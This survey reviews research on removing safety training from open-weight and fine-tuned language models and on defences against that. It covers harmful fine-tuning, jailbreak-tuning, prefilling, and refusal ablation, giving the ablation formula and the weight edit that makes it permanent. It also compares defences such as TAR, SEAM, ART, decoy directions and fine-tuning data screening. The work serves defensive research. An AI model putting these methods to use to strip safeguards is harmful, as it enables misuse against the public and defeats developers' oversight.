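The strongest form of jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.84 across the models and had the highest score on 14 of them. Training all the weights on harmful data averaged 0.82, and LoRA averaged 0.81. The other two forms of jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.79 and 0.76, and training in French also averaged 0.76. The lead of 0.02 is small compared with the differences between judges, and an attacker who knew only the simplest method would do almost as well. The embedding attack had a milder effect on the models with seven or eight billion weights,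 but it was the only attack run without a search, because each run took seven to eight times the resources of fine-tuning.

Hossain and colleagues also compared base models with versions later trained as assistants. The table gives the average StrongREJECT score across the malicious attacks, as graded by the small judge model.

| Model family and size | Base version | Assistant version |
|---|---|---|
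| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The assistant version was less harmful than the base version after attack in every Qwen3 pair and more harmful in every Llama 3 pair. Separate scores for refusal, specificity and persuasiveness help explain the difference. After attack, the assistant version of Qwen3-4B refused more often than the base version (15% against 9%), and its harmful answers were of slightly lower quality. Both versions of the eight-billion-weight Llama model refused 10% of the time, but the assistant's harmful answers were a little more specific and convincing. Meta's assistant training had apparently improved the model's answers in general, and the improvement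 survived the attack. Yi and colleagues saw the same effect in Llama 2.

The separate grades also show that a low score doesn't necessarily mean a model resisted the attack. The smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 on the first judge's scale, compared with 0.84 for the largest, because it was worse at answering. The two models refused almost equally often, 12% and 10% of the time.

Larger models were no safer in three comparisons, though these covered only two large models. In a smaller experiment with 30 combinations of settings, harmful training with LoRA took Qwen3-32B to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. It took Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with eight billion weights. The strongest form of jailbreak-tuning gave 0.88 on Qwen3-32B and 0.89 on Qwen3-8B.

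### Defences under the same search

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had strengthened and published. One used CRL, which trains a model to keep its internal states for harmful requests apart from those for harmless ones. Training on harmless text raised its harm score to 0.26 on average, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary model, so CRL gave some protection against accidental loss of safety training. It gave almost no protection against malicious attacks. Its average harm score after these attacks was 0.85, the same as the ordinary model's, and its worst-case score was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary model.

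TAR did better. Its worst-case score was 0.12 below the ordinary model's, and after malicious attacks it refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the ordinary model. Its average harm score from the small judge model was 0.41, compared with 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the ordinary model scored about 0.45. Part of the loss arose because 22% of its responses didn't give the answer as a letter, as instructed. A grader that also accepted answers written out in words raised the score to 0.24.

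Hossain and colleagues measured lost ability from the defended model's own starting score, so their limit on that loss doesn't correct for damage of this kind. An attack on TAR counted as long as the model's MMLU-Pro score stayed above about 0.16. Some of the fall in harm may therefore come from a less able model writing less useful answers, as with the smallest Qwen3. The higher refusal rate is evidence that some of the resistance was real.

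Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences themselves, mostly with the settings recommended in the original papers, and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the seven defences, including Booster and CRL, left average harm after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level. TAR lowered average harm from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Targeted Vaccine and CTRL, which rewrites the training data, cut MMLU-Pro scores on the Llama models from roughly 0.4 to less than 0.1, and average harm after attacks still reached at least 0.70.

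Some of these failures may not reflect weaknesses in the defences themselves. Training on CTRL's mixture of data without its rewriting step lowered MMLU-Pro scores just as much, so the data or the settings were probably at fault. Another defence, RSN-Tune, retrains only the neurons that seem to matter for safety. Hossain and colleagues found no sign that their version of it worked, but they couldn't get a benefit from the original code either.

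Because researchers had designed several of the defences for weaker attackers, Hossain and colleagues also limited the attack to a short training run on data that was only 2% harmful. They searched for the best settings of Booster and of a simplified version of TAR that simulates a single harmful step, then searched again for the best attack on the resulting models.

| Defence and model | Harm before tuning the defence, weakened attack | Harm after tuning, weakened attack |
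|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Simplified TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The result for Qwen3-8B is very good, and the other two are modest. But every version of both defences, tuned or not, ended at 0.82 or higher against full-strength LoRA training. One paper could therefore report the same Booster model as a success and another as a failure, depending on which attacker each considered.

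Apart from the two larger models, *TamperBench* covers only models with up to eight billion weights. It tests whether models keep refusing, so it doesn't measure how well filtering the training data works. Its nine attacks don't include reinforcement learning, which can remove more refusals than supervised training. This hardly matters for ordinary models, since simpler attacks already succeed, but a defence that did well in *TamperBench* would still need to be tested against it. The suite also omits attacks that need no training, which Kuo and colleagues found can get past both TAR and SEAM.

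### What happens when the attacker keeps training

Hossain and colleagues varied many settings and kept the best result. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) kept the attack's settings fixed and ran it for longer. They reasoned that every defence is designed against a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack, and that a long enough attack will exceed that limit. A developer can't solve this by training the defence for longer, because the attacker chooses how long to train after seeing the released weights.

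The researchers applied six defences, including Vaccine and Booster, to four models with seven or eight billion weights each. They then trained each protected model on 9,000 harmful examples, once at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. During these runs, they measured harm with the StrongREJECT judge and general ability with four standard tests.

Harm was higher at the end than at the start in all 72 runs. A rise as small as 0.022 counted, but the average rise was 0.372. At the highest learning rate, the six protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct finished with harm between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the unprotected model. For Llama-2-7B-Chat protected with Vaccine, harm rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and the model's general ability improved from 45% to 54% during the attack.

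Zloczower and colleagues conclude that the defences mostly delay an attack. That may overstate their effect, because in most of the runs harm rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the unprotected model.

One defence, VAA, held on one model. It trains a model to keep refusing when its weights shift, with extra attention to the safety examples the model handles worst. On Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model derived from Mistral's, harm never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. However, the protected model was weak even before the attacks, with a general ability of 43% compared with 66% for the ordinary version, and the strongest attack lowered it to 38%. On Qwen3-8B, harm rose to 0.363 before falling to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 46% to 26%, roughly the level of guessing. VAA partly succeeded there too, because an attacker would have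 little use for a model that weak.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination once, with one collection of harmful examples, so the exact figures could change with another seed. Their attack also made only three passes through the data, and VAA might fail on Zephyr after six. The study included none of the defences that turn harmful internal states into noise, and neither it nor *TamperBench* tested SEAM or Token Buncher. The evidence that those two withstand harmful training still comes from their creators.

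### Is it worth stopping weak attackers?

Even if no current defence stops a determined attacker, a developer might still want one that works against everyone else. Qi and colleagues think such a defence would count as progress, provided that the developer states this limit plainly. Most people who fine-tune a model don't want to weaken its safety training, and a defence that survives ordinary fine-tuning would keep them from doing so by accident.

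The case for these defences is much weaker against deliberate misuse of open-weight models, because a defence that stops 99 attackers in 100 achieves little if the remaining one shares the modified model. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Raising the number of training steps an attack needs doesn't help much either. Casper and colleagues point out that an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether getting suitable training data could be a more serious obstacle, as O'Brien and colleagues expect for dangerous biology. An attacker who only wants to remove refusals needs very little data.

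A fine-tuning service is different, because its customers can't publish the altered model and the company can limit the length of training. The weakened attack in *TamperBench* is a fair imitation of this setting, and Booster's result on Qwen3-8B suggests that a defence built into the weights could be useful there. However, the tuned Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 0.08, from about 0.45. That is a loss of about 18%, more than the 10% that Hossain and colleagues allowed an attacker to cause.

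A defence built to resist harmful data may not protect against accidents, so that protection also needs its own test. RepNoise was designed to withstand thousands of harmful examples, but 100 harmless ones undid much of its effect.

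## Are gradient attacks more effective than simpler ones?

Refusal ablation and prefilling can make an open-weight model answer harmful requests without a training run. On models with ordinary safety training, ablation seems to remove about as much refusal as fine-tuning does. It also gets past defences built to resist fine-tuning. The clear advantage of training is that it can add new information to the model.

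### Two attacks that need no training

Ablation grew out of experiments by Arditi and colleagues (2024) on 13 chat models. According to Young's summary of the result in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), adding a certain direction to a model's internal state makes the model refuse, and removing that direction suppresses refusal.

To find the direction, the attacker runs the model on some harmful requests and some harmless ones, then averages the internal states in each group. If the two averages are μ_harmful and μ_harmless, the refusal direction is

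r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The product r · h measures how far a state h extends along r. Ablation subtracts that part:

h′ = h − (r · h) r

Suppose a state has only two numbers, and the averages are (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so r = (1, 0). Ablation turns the harmful state (5, 3) into (0, 3), erasing the number that marked the request as harmful. But it also turns the harmless state (1, 3) into (0, 3). This slight disturbance to ordinary requests is one way the edit can damage a model's general ability.

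An attacker can make this subtraction while the model runs or build it into the weights. If a weight matrix W writes its output into the state, replacing W with (I − rrᵀ)W removes the component of every output along r. The result is an ordinary model file that other people can download.

The method requires harmful requests but no harmful answers, and the attacker doesn't have to compute gradients. According to *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026), it takes minutes on consumer hardware. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) reports that thousands of models with their refusals removed are already public.

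Researchers disagree about whether refusal lies along one direction or several. In one study that Young reviews, steering a model along different refusal directions had nearly the same effect. An attacker may therefore not need to remove every direction, even if a model has several.

Prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, is simpler still. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can do this because they control the text that it continues. If safety training mostly affects the first few tokens, a compliant opening takes the model past the point where it would usually refuse. Qi and colleagues often succeeded with the first few tokens of a real harmful answer, while a generic opening tends to achieve less.

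### Ablation against defences built for fine-tuning

Kuo and colleagues tried both attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on versions protected by SEAM and TAR. The table gives attack success rates on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests.

| Version | No attack | Prefilling | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| With SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| With TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

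SEAM failed against ablation because it works by making harmful training ruin the model, and ablation involves no training. TAR did better, although it was also designed to resist fine-tuning.

Kuo and colleagues measured ablation in a way that favors the attacker. They made 96 differently edited copies of each model and counted a request as answered if any copy gave a harmful answer. A real attacker could do this too, but the rates don't describe any single model, and the judge has 96 chances per request to wrongly label an answer harmful. One edit picked at random got harmful answers from the SEAM model on only 4% of the requests. When the researchers used separate requests to choose one edit in advance, the rate was 58%, so a single well-chosen edit accounts for most of the attack's success. For TAR, one edit chosen this way gave 6%, hardly more than the 5% without an attack.

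Ablation succeeded more often on two other sets of requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. It reached 97% on both for the undefended model, and 96% on AdvBench and 93% on HarmBench for the SEAM model. For TAR, the paper reports inconsistent results for the same attack, giving both 62% and 68% on AdvBench and both 33% and 77% on HarmBench. The higher HarmBench figure is more plausible, because the paper also reports 66% for 20 randomly chosen edits, and trying all 96 can't do worse than trying 20 of them.

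Ablation with one edit chosen in advance hardly changed the models' MMLU scores. The undefended model went from 68.0% to 67.0%, the SEAM model from 63.0% to 61.5% and the TAR model from 47.4% to 48.4%. TAR had lowered its model's score by about 20 points before any attack, so some of the model's apparent resistance may come from it being weaker and writing worse answers.

Prefilling had little effect on the larger models, but Kuo and colleagues tried only one fixed opening. Prefilling had a larger effect on small models. On a small Qwen model with SEAM, it raised the success rate from 1% to 34%. Ablation alone reached 16%, and the two together reached 63%. On a three-billion-parameter Llama model with SEAM, ablation alone reached 41% and the combination reached 80%.

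*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 study from the machine learning conference ICML, had similar results. It tested two kinds of attack that don't train the model, ablation and a malicious system prompt combined with prefilling. Both substantially increased the rate of harmful responses from Qwen3.5-9B, a small model whose developers had built safety into its general training, and a one-billion-weight Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. The study concludes that safeguards meant to resist harmful fine-tuning remain brittle against such attacks.

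Kuo and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with ablation, again on BeaverTails. Fine-tuning got harmful answers from the undefended Llama model on 76.6% of requests, and ablation on 99.0%. The figures were 73.4% and 98.0% with SEAM, and 50.4% and 83.0% with TAR. Ablation did better in all three cases, but the test conditions were uneven. Only 100 of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful and the rest were film reviews, a mixture that imitates an attack by a customer of a fine-tuning service rather than by someone who has the weights. Fine-tuning also produced only one model per test, while ablation again had 96 tries at each request.

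The 83.0% for TAR is also hard to reconcile with the 26% in the table above, since both figures come from ablation tested on requests from the same collection. Kuo and colleagues used a different judge for the second experiment, which probably explains much of the gap. TAR may therefore resist ablation less than the first experiment suggests.

### Fine-tuning against prompt changes and model editing

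A fairer test of fine-tuning comes from Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, who compared it with two other kinds of attack. One changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. The other uses ROME and MEMIT, two model-editing methods that researchers developed to correct individual facts. These methods find the weights that seem to store an association and rewrite them so that a given input leads to a chosen output. (Model editing in this sense is different from refusal ablation, and it does use gradients to work out the new values.)

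Gong and colleagues also designed their own attack, SSRA, which trains the model without harmful answers. Its loss has two parts. The first is the average distance between the model's internal states for harmful requests and the original model's states for harmless ones. The second is the average change in the model's states for harmless requests. Lowering the loss makes the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones and otherwise behave as before.

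The table shows the share of 50 harmful requests that each model answered harmfully, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| Changed system prompt | 0.0% | 17.3% | 25.3% |
| Model editing | 64.7% | 54.7% | 74.0% |
| SSRA | 82.7% | 68.0% | 69.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 89.3% | 86.0% | 80.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning did best on all three models, and it changed their average accuracy on three general tests by at most 2.2 points. Model editing was less dependable than it appears from the table. In the main experiments, on three other models, it worked on one. It failed to make the other two much more harmful and often reduced their general ability.

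Changing the system prompt worked on only some models. Before any attack, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 64% of the requests, and the most effective malicious prompt raised this to 90%. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers with any of the prompts, but LoRA training on ten harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 2% to about 91%.

With 50 requests, one answer changes a rate by two percentage points, so the small gap between SSRA and model editing on Qwen-2-7B means little. Fine-tuning's lead over prompt changes is far too large to be due to chance. But Gong and colleagues didn't test refusal ablation, so their results don't show how it compares with training.

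### An edit between ablation and training

Arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA) combines the idea behind SSRA with the small, local changes of ordinary ablation. For each weight matrix it targets, ARA uses gradients to find a limited change that preserves the matrix's outputs on harmless requests and makes its outputs on harmful requests resemble them. It doesn't train the whole model to produce an answer or assume that refusal lies along one direction.

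The developer of ARA reported that removing a direction works worse the newer the model, and that ARA does best on newer models. Young tested this claim on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family. Young edited each model with ARA and with three or four direction-based methods, giving every method the same search budget and the same limit on how far an edit could shift the model's first-token probabilities on harmless requests. An automatic judge counted how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused.

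The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points. A positive number after an edit means the newer model kept more of its refusals.

| Older and newer model | Before any edit | After direction-based edits | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
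| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Safety training was not uniformly harder to remove from newer models. In the Mistral pair, the newer model refused much more often than the older one before the edits, but about as often after them. In both Qwen pairs, the newer model refused more often after direction-based edits, but the gap was about the same as before the edits, so it doesn't show that the newer model resisted them better.

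The OLMo pair fits the developer's claim best. One direction-based edit left the older model refusing 3.6% of the requests and the newer one 65.0%, while ARA left them at 13.3% and 10.8%. The most extreme case is Gemma-4-31B, where the simplest direction-based edit did not reduce refusals (90.1%, compared with 89.3% in the original) but ARA reduced them to 0.6%. The larger Qwen pair does not fit the claim, since after ARA the older model refused 6.1% of the requests and the newer one 40.4%.

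The main weakness is that Young ran each edit only once on each of the larger models, although the search involves chance. On the smallest pair, where Young repeated every search with another random seed, the refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The second run also erased the 14.2-point difference after ARA in the last row of the table. When Young allowed for variation of this size in two ways, only the OLMo increase after direction-based edits stood out under both. Another problem is that Gemma's increase came entirely from requests for malicious code that Young had collected. On the public test sets, the newer Gemma model refused less than the older one.

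A higher refusal rate after an edit doesn't prove that the newer safety training is stronger. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each module's output before adding it to the internal state, which reintroduces part of a removed direction. The paired models also differ in size and design.

Other people had already removed more refusals than Young's search did. One public version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the requests, compared with 14.0% for the best version in the study, and a public version of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. Both public versions had average scores on five ability tests within a point of the original models' scores. The refusals that remained after Young's edits therefore reflect the limits of one search more than the limits of what a determined attacker could achieve.

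### Defences that expect ablation

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's idea to a different attack, ablation. At each training step, the developer ablates a copy of the model, picks the version of the edit that makes harmful answers most likely, and changes the original weights so that the ablated copy is less likely to give those answers. In their tests, the attacker has the weights and may try many edits. On a one-billion-weight Gemma model, ART cut the success rate of ablation on BeaverTails from 93% to 49%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

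On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ART lowered the success rate of ablation from 99.0% to 65.0% but left that of fine-tuning almost unchanged, at 76.8% compared with 76.6%. Combining ART with TAR lowered the rates to 67.0% for ablation and 43.0% for fine-tuning. This is the study's best result against both attacks together, but an attacker using ablation still gets answers to about two thirds of the requests.

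Muhamed and colleagues' defence tries to mislead the attacker about the refusal direction. It rewrites a few little-used neurons so that harmful requests also produce a large decoy signal at right angles to that direction. The difference between the attacker's two averages then points mostly towards the decoy. If the refusal part of the difference has length 1 and the decoy part has length 10, the cosine of the angle between the attacker's direction and the true one is 1/√101, or about 0.1.

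A small overlap doesn't guarantee that refusal survives. If the refusal and decoy signals always appeared in the same proportion, removing their combined direction would remove both. Muhamed and colleagues therefore simulate the attack while optimising the decoys and penalise any change in the model's output. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, random decoys lowered the attack success rate only from 85.1% to 72.3%, while optimised decoys lowered it to 1.8%.

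The defence takes about two minutes on one GPU, and it kept the success rate of standard ablation below 10% in six model families. It assumes an attacker who knows about the decoys but can't get the original model and doesn't fine-tune. Even within those limits, an attacker can remove one direction, estimate a new one, and repeat. Up to eight rounds of this raised the success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to as much as 65%, even against a version of the defence with more varied decoys. After the last round, that protected model scored 5.82 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 7.89 for the undefended model before any attack.

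The same repeated attack also worked against slower defences that retrain the model. Its success rate was 58% against the best of those that Muhamed and colleagues examined, and 60% against another that trains a model while its refusal direction is suppressed. In an earlier test that Young cites, the latter defence had cut the success rate of ablation from 53% to 10%. Young argues that developers should also test defences of this kind against ARA, because it estimates no direction that a decoy could corrupt.

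Russinovich, who also led the work on GRP-Obliteration, assumes that the attacker will remove refusal. *Fool's Gold* therefore trains a model to give fluent but wrong answers once someone has ablated it. During training, the developer simulates ablation and makes falsified answers more likely in that state, while other terms in the loss keep the released model refusing harmful requests and answering ordinary ones as before. The developer then runs a round of DPO with the ablated model's flawed answers as preferred and its usable ones as rejected.

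Russinovich used a harmless marker phrase to check that training can tie a behaviour to an attack that hasn't happened yet. After training under simulated ablation, Qwen3-14B produced the marker in 0.55% of its normal responses and 99.98% of its responses after a real ablation. After ordinary training, it produced the marker in 78.31% of responses before ablation and 0.14% after.

Russinovich tested the defence with requests about chemical and biological hazards and had another model check whether each answer would fail as written. Seven of eight models met the targets set in advance. After ablation, 51% to 90% of their answers had a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models under the same attack. Harmful reinforcement learning removed refusal from the defended Qwen3-14B, but 53% to 63% of its answers to unseen requests were still fatally flawed, compared with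 about 8% for the undefended model. The flaws remained because the reward measured compliance and not truth.

The protected models' StrongREJECT scores were within 0.18 of the undefended models' scores in 14 of 16 comparisons, although the protected models were wrong far more often. An attacker who relied on such a score would conclude that the attack had worked.

*Fool's Gold* assumes that the attacker has no independent source of correct information and that the developer never published an unprotected version of the model. An attacker who combined many answers to the same request could still recover a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the tested requests on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. A jailbreak prompt doesn't trigger the false answers, because it doesn't change the weights. False answers can also be dangerous. An audit found that 6.9% of the protected models' answers might increase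 the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from unprotected models. People who download a modified model for innocent reasons may not know that it gives false answers.

### Cost, ability and new information

The table compares the attacks on open-weight models without special defences. Its entries on success combine results from studies that used different models, judges and numbers of tries, so they are only a rough guide.

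| Attack | What the attacker needs | Refusal removed | General ability | New information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | Control of the answer's first words | Little with a generic opening, more with a specific one | Weights unchanged | Only what the attacker types |
| Refusal ablation | Harmful and harmless requests, minutes of computing | Usually most, but some edits fail | Usually close to the original | None |
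| ARA | The same requests, more computing | Usually most, with large differences between models | Usually close to the original | None |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Harmful requests with answers, minutes to hours | Nearly all | Depends on the data and settings | Whatever the data contains |
| Harmful reinforcement learning | Harmful requests and a scoring model, often under an hour | Nearly all | Usually close to the original | Little, unless the scorer can check facts |

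Cost is hardly a reason to prefer ablation to fine-tuning. In Young's study of models with 22 to 32 billion weights, searching for a direction-based edit took a median of 18 minutes on one high-end GPU, and searching for an ARA edit took 81 minutes. *Badllama 3* showed that fine-tuning a larger model can take less than an hour and cost a few dollars. However, ablation spares the attacker the work of collecting or writing harmful answers. Emulated disalignment also avoids that work, but the attacker has to run two models together.

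Gong and colleagues found that fine-tuning beat prompt changes and fact-editing methods. In the GRP-Obliteration tests, reinforcement learning and ablation performed nearly equally, excluding the badly damaged Mistral models. Kuo and colleagues found that ablation beat fine-tuning on a mostly harmless mixture of data, but ablation had many more tries. None of these studies ran full-strength supervised fine-tuning and ablation on the same models with equal numbers of tries, so the claim that they remove about the same amount of refusal is inferred from separate studies. This inference is reasonable for undefended models, where both methods usually leave few refusals.

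For a defended model, the better attack depends on the defence. The SEAM defence damages the model when an attacker trains it, but ablation avoids this damage. The ART defence was built against ablation and did not hinder fine-tuning. An attacker can try both attacks, so a developer gains little from a defence that stops only one.

The evidence that training adds information is stronger, because Russinovich tested this with a control. He compared two ablated copies of Qwen3-14B, one protected by *Fool's Gold* and one undefended, by the share of critical details each got right in its answers. The protected copy got 16% right and the undefended one 53%. After fine-tuning on the same answers from an unrelated model, both got 38% right. When Russinovich instead trained the undefended copy on a falsified version of those answers, its share fell to 16%.

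Fine-tuning therefore repaired the protected model but made the undefended one worse, because the undefended model already had more knowledge than the training data could add. Zhan and colleagues found no such loss when they trained GPT-4 on a weaker model's answers, but their multiple-choice exam may not reveal errors in longer answers. If a model already has the knowledge an attacker wants, ablation may produce more accurate answers than fine-tuning on mediocre data. Training is worth the extra effort when the attacker has accurate information that the model lacks.

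## What can a company do when customers fine-tune its models?

A customer of a fine-tuning service has far fewer options than an attacker who has downloaded the weights. Refusal ablation, for example, requires access to the model's weights or internal states, which the customer never sees. The company can inspect the training data, choose the training algorithm, test the finished model, refuse to run it, filter its answers and withdraw it later.

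Even without other safeguards, a company that hosts a fine-tuned model can end its use by withdrawing it. In 2023 researchers removed refusals from downloaded copies of Llama 2, and from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Anyone with an altered copy of Llama 2 can keep using it indefinitely, but the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were due to stop working on 23 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

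### Who offers fine-tuning in late 2026

| Company | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Recent customers only, until 6 January 2027 | Recent customers only, until 6 January 2027 | Probably no model left |
| Microsoft | Some OpenAI and open-weight models | Some OpenAI models | GPT-5, for approved customers |
| Google | Gemini models | Gemini models | Listed in a beta interface |

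OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. In May 2026 it shut out organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027. On 14 January OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned versions. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists only o4-mini for reinforcement learning, and that model was due to shut down in October 2026.

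In May 2026 Microsoft offered supervised and preference training for small versions of GPT-4.1, and supervised training for open-weight models such as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The GPT-4.1 offers may have ended since, because Microsoft had scheduled those models to retire on 14 October. Microsoft requires customers to apply for access to reinforcement learning on GPT-5 (Microsoft, 2026). Google offers supervised and preference tuning for its Gemini models (Google Cloud, *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*; *About preference tuning for Gemini models*), and Google Cloud's *REST Resource* includes settings for reinforcement tuning.

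OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and advice on committing crimes. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning*. Before reinforcement learning, it also automatically screens the customer's data.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a check on the training data and another on the finished model, which Microsoft tests in simulated conversations. Both checks cover violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. That list doesn't include fraud or hacking, whereas OpenAI's category for illicit advice covers crime in general. Customers can't change Microsoft's thresholds, and Microsoft doesn't charge them for a job that fails either check.

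### Screening the data

A content filter reads the customer's examples and flags those that look harmful. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless examples, it will flag about ten in an honest dataset of 1,000, so the company can't reject every dataset that contains a flagged example. Accepting a dataset with ten flagged examples is also unsafe, because ten harmful examples were enough to remove most refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. The company can instead delete the flagged examples and train on the rest. Honest customers would lose only about 1% of their examples, but any harmful examples that the filter missed would remain.

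Better filters would not solve the whole problem. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) shows that checking examples one at a time cannot catch all harmful data, because a dataset can do harm even when each example looks harmless.

*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) proposes judging the dataset as a whole. The method gives each of the customer's examples a weight w_i, with all the weights adding up to 1, and looks for the weights that minimise

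(1 − λ) OT(P, Q) − λ OT(P, M)

P is the weighted customer data, Q is a small set of trusted examples from the same kind of task, and M is a set of harmful examples. OT, the optimal transport distance, is the smallest possible total of weight moved times distance moved when turning one set of weighted examples into another. Two examples are further apart when the aligned model's internal states for them are less alike. The first term pulls the data towards the trusted set, the second pushes it away from the harmful set, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance.

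Suppose the customer has two examples, A and B, while Q contains one trusted example and M contains one harmful example. A is at a distance of 0.2 from the trusted example and 0.9 from the harmful one. B is at a distance of 0.6 from the trusted example and 0.1 from the harmful one. With λ = 0.5 and weights of w on A and 1 − w on B, the objective is 0.25 − 0.6w. The method minimizes this by putting all the weight on A. When Q is larger, each trusted example has to receive an equal share of the weight, and this favors keeping a varied selection of the customer's data.

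The company then trains on the K examples with the largest weights. It also scales each example's influence in proportion to e^(w_i), but this can hardly matter. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, the average weight is 0.001, and an example with ten times that weight would count only about 1% more than an average one. Nearly all the protection must therefore come from discarding the other examples.

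*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* reports better safety with competitive performance on the customer's task. But somebody has to vet a few dozen trusted examples for each kind of task. The method may also discard legitimate data that resembles the harmful set, so a hospital or a security firm could lose much of what it wanted the model to learn.

### Weighting single tokens

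Harmful and useful text can also share one example. A filter may then overlook the harmful part, and deleting the example would lose the useful part. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, therefore adjust the training token by token. They compare the original aligned model with a copy that they have deliberately trained on harmful data. If the next token of a training answer has probability p under the aligned model and q under the harmful copy, their loss multiplies the usual gradient for that token by approximately

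2p / (p + q)

with an upper limit of 1. (The approximation holds when β, which plays the same role as in DPO, is small.) A token with a probability of 30% under both models has a weight of 1, so the model learns it normally. If the aligned model gives a token 1% and the harmful copy gives it 60%, the weight is about 0.03, and the model learns almost nothing from it.

Qi and colleagues' constrained loss protects a fixed stretch at the start of each answer, whereas this method can suppress harmful text wherever the two models' predictions differ on it. An and colleagues report that it preserved safety whether the harmful text appeared alone or in the same example as useful text, and that the model still learned the customer's task.

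The measured suppression was strongest on the first few tokens of harmful answers, which fits the evidence for shallow alignment. But later in a harmful answer, p and q are often close, so training proceeds almost normally there. The method may therefore preserve refusal while the model still learns any new facts in the harmful text.

### Removing the conflict between two gradients

The simplest change to the training itself is to mix safety examples into the customer's data. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this and several other defences on Google's Gemma-3-4B. The model was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, most of them film reviews, and the defences used 100 safety examples. The table shows the share of answers to harmful requests that a safety classifier flagged, for three proportions of harmful training data. Lisa is an earlier method that alternates between training on the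 customer's data and training on the safety data.

| Defence | 5% harmful | 15% harmful | 25% harmful | Average accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 53.0% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 3.1% | 24.2% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| Lisa | 13.1% | 36.5% | 44.5% | 94.1% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

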